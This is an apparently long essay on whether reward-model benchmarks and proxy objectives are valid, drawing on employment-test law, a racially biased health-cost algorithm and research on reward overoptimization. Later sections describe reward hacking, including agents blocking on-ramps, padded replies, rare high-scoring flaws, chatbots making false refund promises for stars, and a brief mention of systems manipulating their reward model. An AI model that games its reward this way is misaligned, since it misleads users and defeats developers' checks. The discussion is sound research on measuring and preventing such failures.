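Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four. They then checked the scores against two uses of reward models. In one, best-of-16 sampling, a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model selects one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers, far higher than for any hiring test.

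The other use was training. They used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 produced similar averages, between 59.5 and 60.7. Three with higher benchmark scores, from 69 to 73, produced averages of only 54.5 to 56.4. These three shared a base model with the language model being trained, but they started from a version of it with different later training.

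Malik and colleagues published the figures for all 17 reward models, which give a correlation of about 0.72 between benchmark score and training result. But three of the models were very poor because the researchers had deliberately trained them on reversed preferences, and without those three the correlation is about −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a very poor reward model, but a developer choosing among the other 14 would have done worse by taking the top scorer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation among top models for the original RewardBench.

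The 0.87 correlation also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak language model to write the 16 answers because stronger models got most of them right, which left little difference in quality for the reward models to detect. Range restriction applies here too, so a retailer with a strong chatbot should expect a lower correlation.

Under the guidelines, evidence that justifies using a test to screen out unsuitable applicants may not justify ranking applicants by score, so an employer needs evidence for the way it uses the test. Similarly, a developer who trains on a reward model needs evidence about training, which the best-of-16 result doesn't provide.

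Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ran a more systematic test, training each of four small language models with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement from training stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement mainly with another reward model, which stood in for human preferences, but saw similar trends when a GPT model was the judge.

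Their explanation is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while training does not. Training makes a reply more likely if its score is above the chatbot's current average for that message. If a reward model ranks two bad replies in the wrong order but scores both below average, the mistake does little harm. Mistakes about replies the chatbot would almost never write hardly matter either. When Shang and colleagues stopped counting mistakes in ranking two below-average replies, the correlations usually improved but remained weak.

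A reward model can also be right for bad reasons. For example, it might prefer a sympathetic reply because the reply has bullet points, and training would then produce bullet points. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain their verdicts. Their scores were within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. Training with the first steadily improved a language model, while training with the second made its performance collapse. On one benchmark, the explanations for 59% of the second model's correct verdicts did not match the reference reasons, compared with 40% for the first.

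Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of training, while a measure that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. The difference is large, but they tested few reward models and had trained some of them to do well on the new measure. The accuracies on one benchmark also all lay between about 73% and 76%, and this narrow range may explain part of the weak correlation. Even so, a developer has to choose among models in the same range, where accuracy is still a poor guide.

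Benchmarks seem to predict results better when they resemble the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that used 17 reward models to train a language model on prompts in several languages. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while scores on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. The benchmark's creators also ran the comparison, so an independent repetition would be useful. Shang and colleagues, who had no benchmark of their own to promote, also found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement less well than accuracy on examples from the prompts used in training.

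### Reputation and borrowed evidence

The retailer did not build its chatbot and will probably want to rely on whatever the developer can show. Under the guidelines, employers in a similar position, who buy a test from a publisher, can't substitute reputation for evidence. They can't rely on the test's name, the publisher's sales literature, the seller's credentials, testimonials, or figures on how many other companies use the test.

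An AI developer may offer equivalent evidence by calling its product a "helpfulness model", listing well-known customers, or pointing out that everyone uses a particular benchmark. Even a benchmark's popularity is poor evidence of its quality. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time on one set of airline-booking tasks.

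A publisher's validation study is different because it contains data. An employer can rely on one if it meets the usual standards and includes evidence that the test is fair to the groups in the employer's labour market. The employer also has to show, by analysing its own job and the one in the study, that people in both perform substantially the same major work behaviours. It can't use the study if some other difference is likely to affect validity significantly, and it remains legally responsible either way.

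Many psychologists consider the similarity requirement too strict. Drawing on decades of studies, they argue that mental ability tests predict performance to some extent in almost every job, so repeating the study at each workplace mostly produces small samples and confusing results, as at Albemarle. For reward models, however, the evidence suggests that similarity matters. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the three reward models with the highest benchmark scores did little to improve a language model that shared their base model but had different later training. The guidelines would bar an employer from borrowing a study if a difference between two workplaces mattered that much.

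Suppose the developer gives the retailer a report showing that the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with solved problems in a software company's customer support. The retailer would have to ask whether those customers wanted similar things to its own. Software support may consist largely of explaining how to do something, and a customer who gets a wrong explanation finds out quickly and leaves one star, but a customer wrongly led to expect a refund may not find out for weeks. The retailer would also need to know whether the developer tested the same version of the chatbot, with similar standing instructions, in the languages the retailer's customers use.

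The audit should also check whether the customers in the report were real people, because developers often test agents on customers played by another AI model. According to Caban, one study compared such simulations with real people in four countries and found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a report based on them might not satisfy the fairness requirement.

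If the report doesn't fit, the retailer can run a small check itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the 0.05 level, it needs about 85 refund conversations. Two staff members spending ten minutes each on every conversation would need about 28 hours in total. If the result were exactly 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.48, so the retailer would know that the scores were correlated with solved problems but not whether the correlation was strong. The result might not hold after further training on the same reward.

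## Deciding which outcome an objective should be checked against

Suppose the retailer's study finds that customers who received replies with high predicted ratings were much less likely to contact the company again within two weeks. Some stayed silent because the chatbot had solved their problem, but others had given up or were still waiting for a refund they would never get. The study counts them all as successes. Psychologists call this the criterion problem: a test can predict its outcome measure well even though the measure is a poor stand-in for the result people care about.

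### What star ratings leave out and wrongly include

An outcome measure is deficient if it leaves out part of the intended outcome, and contaminated if it reflects unrelated factors. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls these faults construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, and holds that both threaten every assessment.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate how this could happen with the chatbot's star ratings. In the first, the chatbot tells a customer that her refund is on its way, and she leaves five stars that evening. Three weeks later she learns that the store's policy never allowed a refund. Her rating is deficient because it leaves out whether the chatbot told her the truth. In the second, a customer's sofa arrives with a broken leg. The chatbot arranges a replacement in two minutes, but he leaves one star because he is furious with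 the delivery company. His rating is contaminated because it reflects the delivery company's carelessness.

Broken sofas affect the ratings of good and bad replies alike, so over thousands of conversations they mostly add noise. Contamination does more damage when it comes from the replies themselves. Suppose customers give extra stars for warmth. With every quantity rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, let

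rating = 0.5 × (problem solved) + 0.7 × (warmth) + chance,

and suppose warm replies solve no more problems than cool ones. A reward model that detected only warmth would have a correlation of 0.7 with the ratings and zero with solved problems.

The retailer therefore can't validate its reward model in two separate steps, by showing that predictions match ratings and that ratings match solved problems. If those two correlations are *a* and *b*, the correlation between predictions and solved problems can lie anywhere in the range

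*ab* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)].

With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5, that range is −0.27 to 0.97. Two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1, which is rare with ratings of this kind, so the retailer has to compare the predictions with solved problems directly.

### Health costs and health needs

The clearest historical case is a commercial algorithm that helps American hospitals choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such algorithms to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

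The researchers obtained scores, insurance claims and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital. They also knew the algorithm's objective, which outsiders seldom know. The algorithm used a patient's claims from the previous year, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the current year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

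The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the score only with later costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The comparison with illness gave a very different result. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

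The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, childcare, distrust of doctors and doctors' own biases may have kept some Black patients from getting care. Cost was therefore a deficient measure of need, because it left out untreated illness, and a contaminated one, because it reflected how easily a patient could get treatment.

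To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation did not measure real enrolment, and a working algorithm would probably produce a smaller increase because it would have to predict information about illness that the simulation already had.

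In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the patients, changing only the objective, and tested them on the rest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
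| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

One of the three objectives selected almost twice as large a share of Black patients as another, though all three would have sounded reasonable in a design memo. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original algorithm. Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

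The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried an objective that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

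### What later work adds

Better data does not correct a wrong objective and can make its effects worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. One model used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending. The other used only the 128 inputs that described current health. For every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

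Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects who has good access to care. If two patients are equally ill, using past spending as an input gives a higher score to the one who sees doctors more often. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs. But applying this result requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the builder usually lacks.

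How accurate a model is depends on what it is used for. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* reports on a newer cost model for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The new model places 15.8% of Black and 22.9% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the existing model. The new figures are close to the actual ones. Medicare uses such predictions to set payments to insurers, so cost is the right target. But a hospital that used the new model to look for sick people would probably miss more of them than if it used the existing model.

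Counting chronic conditions has a similar but smaller defect than counting costs, because a patient who never sees a doctor has few recorded diagnoses. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* warns that underdiagnosis in minority groups probably makes its own estimates of disparities too small. An auditor can at least compare imperfect measures with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could identify the least biased of the three outcomes from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

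*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* draws the more pessimistic conclusion that a conventional validity check would have cleared the cost algorithm, because the algorithm's failure was ethical. A check against later costs would have cleared it, but comparing the scores with diagnoses and blood tests is also a fairly ordinary validity check, and the algorithm failed that one. Which checks an auditor should demand depends on what validity means, which psychologists have disagreed about since the 1950s.

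### Four accounts of validity

An employer who cares only about a machine operator's error rate can check a test against error rates alone. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed cases where no available measure fully captures the attribute, so checking each measure against a better one would never end. They proposed that the tester write down a theory, called a nomological network, of how the attribute relates to things people can observe, and test many of its predictions.

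In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with poorer thinking under electric shock, but not with career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation, though no single result defines it.

For the retailer, this would mean predicting that high-scoring replies lead to fewer repeat contacts, fewer refund disputes and more approval from staff who know the policy, and that padding a reply does not raise its score. If higher-scoring replies won more approval but led to more refund disputes, the claim that the scores measure helpfulness would be in doubt. Cronbach and Meehl write that "rationalization is not construct validation". They allow a tester to revise the theory after a bad result,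 but not to keep explaining bad results away.

Their account also allows people to trust a measure over the one that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch, and now they trust the thermometer when the two disagree. A developer could therefore argue that its reward model's scores measure the quality of replies better than customers' judgments do. But it would need the kind of evidence that supports thermometers, such as evidence that the scores are more closely and regularly related to other outcomes.

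Messick treats validity as a single judgement, based on content, correlations and all other evidence, about what a score means and how people may use it. Validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, so the same star ratings could be valid for spotting rude replies and invalid for training. The judgement also includes harm caused by a flaw in the score, as when sick patients miss out because it overlooks untreated illness. An unwelcome result from an accurate score is a problem of social policy.

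Messick admits that people will dispute what counts as contamination. For example, skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Warmth raises the same difficulty for the retailer, because it has no bearing on whether a statement about refunds is true but may be part of helping someone who is upset. The retailer should say whether it means accuracy or help before it sees the results.

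Michael Kane, another test theorist, treats validity as an argument. In his view, anyone who uses a score must state each inference that leads from the score to its use and give evidence for each one.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) object that all this confuses what validity is with how people find out about it. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other attributes do not establish this. For example, the retailer's easy questions raise the correlation no matter how the chatbot words its reply.

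The causal account suggests a direct test that suits reward models especially well, because an auditor can rewrite a reply but can't alter an applicant's intelligence. The auditor would write four answers to the same refund request, varying accuracy and warmth separately, and have the reward model score them. The predicted ratings might be:

| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.1 | 3.8 |
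| Misleading | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Here warmth adds about 1.75 stars and accuracy subtracts about 0.75. This reward model gives lower scores to accurate answers about refunds, regardless of how its scores correlate with solved problems across all conversations. The auditor would repeat the test on many requests, since a single rewrite can change more than intended.

The causal account's other requirement, that the attribute exist, is harder to meet for claims about a whole system. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews attempts to give language models psychological tests. In one study, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. Models have also agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. If small changes of wording reversed a chatbot's behaviour in the same way, there might be no stable trait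 of harmlessness for a test to measure. The helpfulness of a particular reply is easier to establish, because it depends on what the customer needed and what the reply told her.

### From star ratings to a helpful chatbot

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, since one concerns what validity is and the other how to establish it. For an auditor, Kane's approach has the advantage of showing where the evidence is missing. The retailer's claim is that rewarding predicted ratings makes its chatbot more helpful, and it rests on four inferences:

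| Inference | What the retailer must show | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The reward model's number matches the stars the customer would give | The model overrates long replies |
| Generalisation | The ratings represent customers and conversations in general | Only delighted or angry customers leave ratings |
| **Extrapolation (weakest link)** | Replies with more stars do more to solve customers' problems | Customers rate a promise before they know whether it is true |
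| Decision | Training on the score produces a more helpful chatbot without excessive harm | Training favours replies that earn stars in other ways |

Extrapolation is the weakest link because the other evidence either depends on it or doesn't test it. The retailer can test scoring with ratings it already holds, and generalisation by asking a random sample of customers for ratings, but neither test would show whether a refund arrived. The decision to train on the score is a separate problem because training changes the replies. A trial could compare chatbots trained with and without the reward, but it would still need a sound measure of helpfulness to decide which one was better.

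Assessing the evidence for each inference separately can also mislead an auditor. Suppose the auditor is 80% sure of each inference, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the retailer has failed to show that its claim is more likely true than not. If the auditor is only 50% sure of the extrapolation, even perfect evidence for the other three would bring the whole claim only to 50%, and the party with the burden of persuasion loses a tie.

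### Why sampling the work is not enough

A developer might try to avoid finding an outcome measure by using content validation, which means showing that its test samples the chatbot's actual work. Cronbach and Meehl describe this method as defining the full range of relevant tasks and sampling from it systematically.

The Uniform Guidelines accept a test's resemblance to the job as evidence for a typing test but not for a test of judgement or common sense. An employer can watch an applicant type but has to infer judgement from the applicant's answers, and resemblance does not support that inference. For traits like judgement, the guidelines require evidence that the test measures the trait and that the trait matters for the work, normally including a study that compares scores with performance. Without this requirement, an employer could label a set of puzzles "judgement", point out that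 managers need judgement, and skip the study.

The same reasoning applies to a developer's claims about a store's chatbot. Whether the chatbot states the return period correctly is observable, and staff marking its answers to a random sample of refund questions against the store's policy would provide good evidence. Helpfulness, however, is a construct. If raters mark 1,000 real conversations as helpful, the developer has shown that the replies seemed helpful to raters but still needs evidence about what happened to the customers.

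Harmlessness is even harder to test. Suppose a developer sends a chatbot dangerous requests and counts refusals. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score, and the test would miss harms such as users' dependence on the chatbot. Harmlessness is also a claim about what a system will not do in any situation, so the developer would have to sample from situations nobody has thought of. The developer would do better to claim only the specific behaviour it tested, such as refusing to give instructions for making a particular poison.

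### Validity theory for algorithms and benchmarks

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) turn the theory into questions for organisations considering a predictive tool. They want organisations to examine validity before fairness, because it is hard to judge whether an algorithm is fair if it does not predict what its builders think it does. They also warn that looking right is a very weak requirement for a measure. For example, the share of positive comments about a product looks like a measure of customers' satisfaction, but it may not be an accurate one.

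One useful question is what an AI system's builders would ask an oracle that knew the future. The builders then consider for whom the oracle's answer would differ from the outcomes in their data. For a child abuse hotline, they might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records show whether someone reports the family again, but people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour than other families at the same level of risk. The records also show whether the agency removes a child from home, but only when it investigates the report.

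The retailer might ask the oracle whether a customer will get what the chatbot led her to expect. Star ratings would differ most from the oracle's answer in refund conversations, and repeat contacts would differ most for customers who give up easily. The question suggests a better outcome measure, the retailer's existing payment records, which show whether each refund went through.

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan go further in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They examine eight consequential uses of machine learning in which decisions about individuals rest on predictions of their future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that a mismatch between the predicted target and the intended outcome is one of several faults that redesign does not easily fix, and that developers should have to show that such tools are not harmful. This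 burden is close to the employer's under the three-step rule. Their argument concerns predictions about people, so it does not automatically apply to a chatbot's reward.

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish modest claims based on benchmark scores from ambitious ones. A score supports a claim about how a model will do on new examples of the same kind if the test data played no part in building the model, were drawn at random from the same source as those examples, and are numerous enough. A claim about a general ability needs more evidence. Researchers who treat scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as evidence of progress in image recognition generally must also show that the gains carry over to other collections. If the evidence falls short, they have to narrow the claim. A developer whose evidence comes from software support would likewise have to stop calling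 its score "helpfulness" and claim only that it predicts solved problems in software support.

Agreement among several benchmarks may not help much. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that when researchers use standard statistical models to extract an ability from many benchmark results, the "ability" is often little more than the size of the language model. The same could happen with reward models. Four measures of helpfulness might agree because they all score long replies higher, so an auditor should check whether they still agree when comparing replies of equal length.

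### Value judgements and what evidence can settle

A deployer may object that choosing a goal is a value judgement, which no study can validate. A retailer that prefers brief answers to thorough ones has made no factual mistake. Cronbach and Meehl recognise a related limit on validating tests. If one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test is valid may convince the other that it isn't. The retailer may likewise think a helpful reply gives customers what they ask for, while a regulator thinks it serves customers' interests.

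Much of what a deployer has to justify is still factual. The health algorithm's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, and the hospital data showed that it did this badly for Black patients. Reaching that conclusion did not require settling what hospitals owe their patients. The manufacturer could have said that its real goal was to find expensive patients, but then hospitals would have known they were buying a tool for that purpose.

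Values also tend to rest on factual assumptions. Someone might defend predicting cost on the grounds that the programme is supposed to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so they do not reduce every kind of cost. The programme was also based on the assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most, which a trial could test. Shepard makes a similar demand of school-readiness tests in *Evaluating Test Validity*. To justify keeping low scorers out of school for a year, a school has to show that waiting helps them, not only that scores correlate with later schoolwork.

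An auditor can keep the factual and moral questions apart by making a separate finding on each. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the term "validity" has confused support for what a score means with support for using it, which he considers incompatible concerns. Messick's unified account combines them. Cizek's separation is more practical for an audit, because a testing expert can report whether the reward measures solved problems without deciding how many misled customers are acceptable.

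That second decision is easier once the facts are known. The star reward results in 27 more misled customers per thousand refund conversations. Suppose a sound study finds that it also results in 20 more solved problems per thousand. Keeping the reward then makes sense only to someone who thinks solving a customer's problem does at least 1.35 times as much good as misleading a customer does harm (27/20). If it resulted in 200 more solved problems, dropping it would make sense only to someone who thinks misleading a customer is at least 7.4 times as bad as leaving a problem unsolved (200/27). The study cannot determine which ratio is right, but people who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree on whether to keep the reward.

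When the candidate outcomes don't agree, someone has to choose between them, and the people affected should be heard. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* recommends broad consultation before anyone sets a fair spending target. A furniture retailer doesn't need to consult the public about its chatbot, but it should at least write down its intended outcome before the study begins. Otherwise it could measure ratings, repeat contacts and refund payments, then claim that the one with the best result had been its goal all along.

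## Why an objective can stop being valid once it is optimised

Suppose the furniture retailer has chosen a sound outcome measure, such as whether customers received the refunds the chatbot led them to expect. In last year's conversations, replies with high predicted ratings did well on this measure. The retailer then trains the chatbot to earn high predicted ratings. This training is meant to change the chatbot's replies, but the retailer's study covered only replies written before it.

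A hiring test does not change applicants in this way, but under the employment rules it can still be good enough for one use and not for a more demanding one.

### Passing and ranking

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer may need stronger evidence to rank applicants than to screen them with a pass mark, if ranking has the greater adverse impact.

The reason is statistical. An employer who turns away the lower-scoring half of applicants needs the test only to separate the weak from the strong. An employer who hires the top scorer out of 16 relies on small differences among people who all did well, and the winner's score is likely to be partly luck. The second employer applies more **optimisation pressure**, which is how strongly a process selects or trains for high scores. Training a chatbot on a reward can apply far more pressure than either employer does.

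### How selection favours error

Let the reward for a reply be *R* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is the reply's true value to the customer and *E* is the reward model's error. Suppose *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 3. The reward then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and its correlation with true value is 1/2 = 0.5, which few hiring tests match in predicting job performance.

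Now the chatbot writes 16 replies to each message and the retailer sends the one with the highest reward. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen reply has an average reward of 3.53. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of this is real. With these means of zero, it is

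expected *V* = *R* × Var(*V*) / [Var(*V*) + Var(*E*)] = *R*/4.

The chosen reply is therefore better than an average one by only 0.88. The other 2.65 is error.

| How the retailer uses the reward | Average reward | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends any reply with above-average reward | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Sends the best of 16 | 3.53 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| Sends the best of 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 4.86 |

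A retailer that trusted the reward would overestimate its improvement fourfold in every row. Gao and colleagues treat this as one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The adage overstates the problem here. True value keeps rising as selection gets stricter, so the reward remains useful even though it exaggerates the gains. Customers would end up worse off only if the errors had a different pattern.

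### Rare errors with very high scores

Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the reward model score it 20, regardless of the rest of the reply. Replies with this phrase are no better or worse for the customer than average. The other 999 are unchanged.

| Replies to choose from | Chance that at least one has the phrase | True value without the flaw | True value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
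| 16 | 1.6% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1.93 | 0.00 |

The flaw hardly matters when the retailer chooses from 16 replies, but when it chooses from 10,000, it nearly always sends one with the phrase, and all the benefit of choosing disappears. If the phrase were a false promise of a refund, the true value would fall below zero.

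A validation study would probably miss this flaw, because it lowers the correlation across all replies only from 0.50 to 0.48, and a random sample of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Lukas Fluri and colleagues prove a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A low enough average error guarantees a good result after optimisation, but for any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can reach that level and optimisation can still produce a system far worse than the best available.

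*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how quickly errors in the reward become rarer as they get larger. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a reply with an enormous reward probably earned some of it by being good. If the errors are heavy-tailed, extreme values are much more common, and the most likely explanation for an enormous reward is one enormous error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if heavy-tailed errors are independent of true value and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average value of replies above a reward threshold approaches the average for all replies as the threshold rises. If large errors become rare fast enough and true value has no upper limit, the replies above the threshold instead get better without limit.

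Developers usually try to contain the problem by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. They measure this distance by KL divergence, which is zero if the new model gives every reply the same probability as the old one and grows as the probabilities diverge. The penalty is unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model could then give extreme replies just often enough to raise its average reward as high as one likes while its divergence stays close to zero.

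They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 pieces of text from a Llama chat model, the rewards from one of them looked roughly normally distributed. This is reassuring, but they could examine only the rewards, because nobody had the true values needed to calculate the errors. Their favourable theorems also assume that error is independent of true value, which they concede seems to be false in practice.

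They note that a reward with an upper limit rules out the extreme case. But a limit does not protect the retailer in the example, where the phrase always earns exactly 20 and the replies that reach 20 are mediocre. Predicted star ratings stop at five, but a reply that gets five stars may still be dishonest.

### Correlations that hold only for the old behaviour

The flaw in the example is hidden because replies containing the phrase are rare until someone selects for them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of **reward hacking** on this observation. The term refers to gaining reward in ways that do not serve the intended outcome. The definition starts from a reference system, such as the chatbot before training. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true objective in situations the reference system reaches. Reward hacking occurs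 if optimising the proxy produces a system that does worse on the true objective than the reference system did.

In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true objective is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so no study of ordinary traffic would have revealed how poorly average speed tracks journey times when cars do this.

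The same thing happened in all five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, but the scales differ between rows.

| Environment | Reference system | After optimising the proxy | With the best limit on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
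| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column is as important as the third. Each of these proxies could improve the system as long as training kept its behaviour close enough to the original. Whether average speed is a valid objective therefore depends on how hard someone optimises it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a minimum for the true improvement. With gains in standard deviations, it is

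true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [reward gain − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²)],

where *r* is the correlation under the reference system and *χ*² measures how much more often the new system does things that the old one seldom did. For choosing the best of *n* replies to a message, *χ*² is *n*²/(2*n* − 1) − 1. If rewards are normally distributed and *r* is 0.5, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.13 for the best of two and 0.02 for the best of five. From the best of six onwards, it guarantees nothing. A correlation of 0.9 extends the guarantee past the best of 50.

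This guarantee describes the worst case, and the retailer would usually do better. But without further evidence about the errors, a correlation can establish only the guarantee. A correlation that an employer would be very pleased with is enough to justify choosing among five replies.

### How much pressure a reward model can take

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They used its labels on pairs of replies to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the large one's scores.

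The large model's scores rose at first and later fell, while the scores from the small models went on rising. For choosing the best of *n*, the large model's score closely followed

score = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The score therefore peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to the best of 1,000, then tested it up to the best of 60,000. Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training on a reward, produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more data made the result better.

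Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any the reward model had learned from. For example, a preference for longer answers may be sound within the training data, but optimisation produces answers far longer than anyone wants. A related fault arises when informative answers happen to be long, because padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. Gao and colleagues also mention systems that deliberately manipulate their reward model. They consider their own models too weak to do this, and warn that their formulas might fail for stronger ones.

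The experiment also leaves out part of the retailer's problem, because it treated the large reward model as correct by definition. Real customers give five stars to promises that turn out to be false, so besides the chatbot drifting away from the ratings, the ratings themselves can be wrong.

A newer experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), links the safe amount of optimisation pressure to the amount of data. The achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, more optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. To justify doubling the divergence, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

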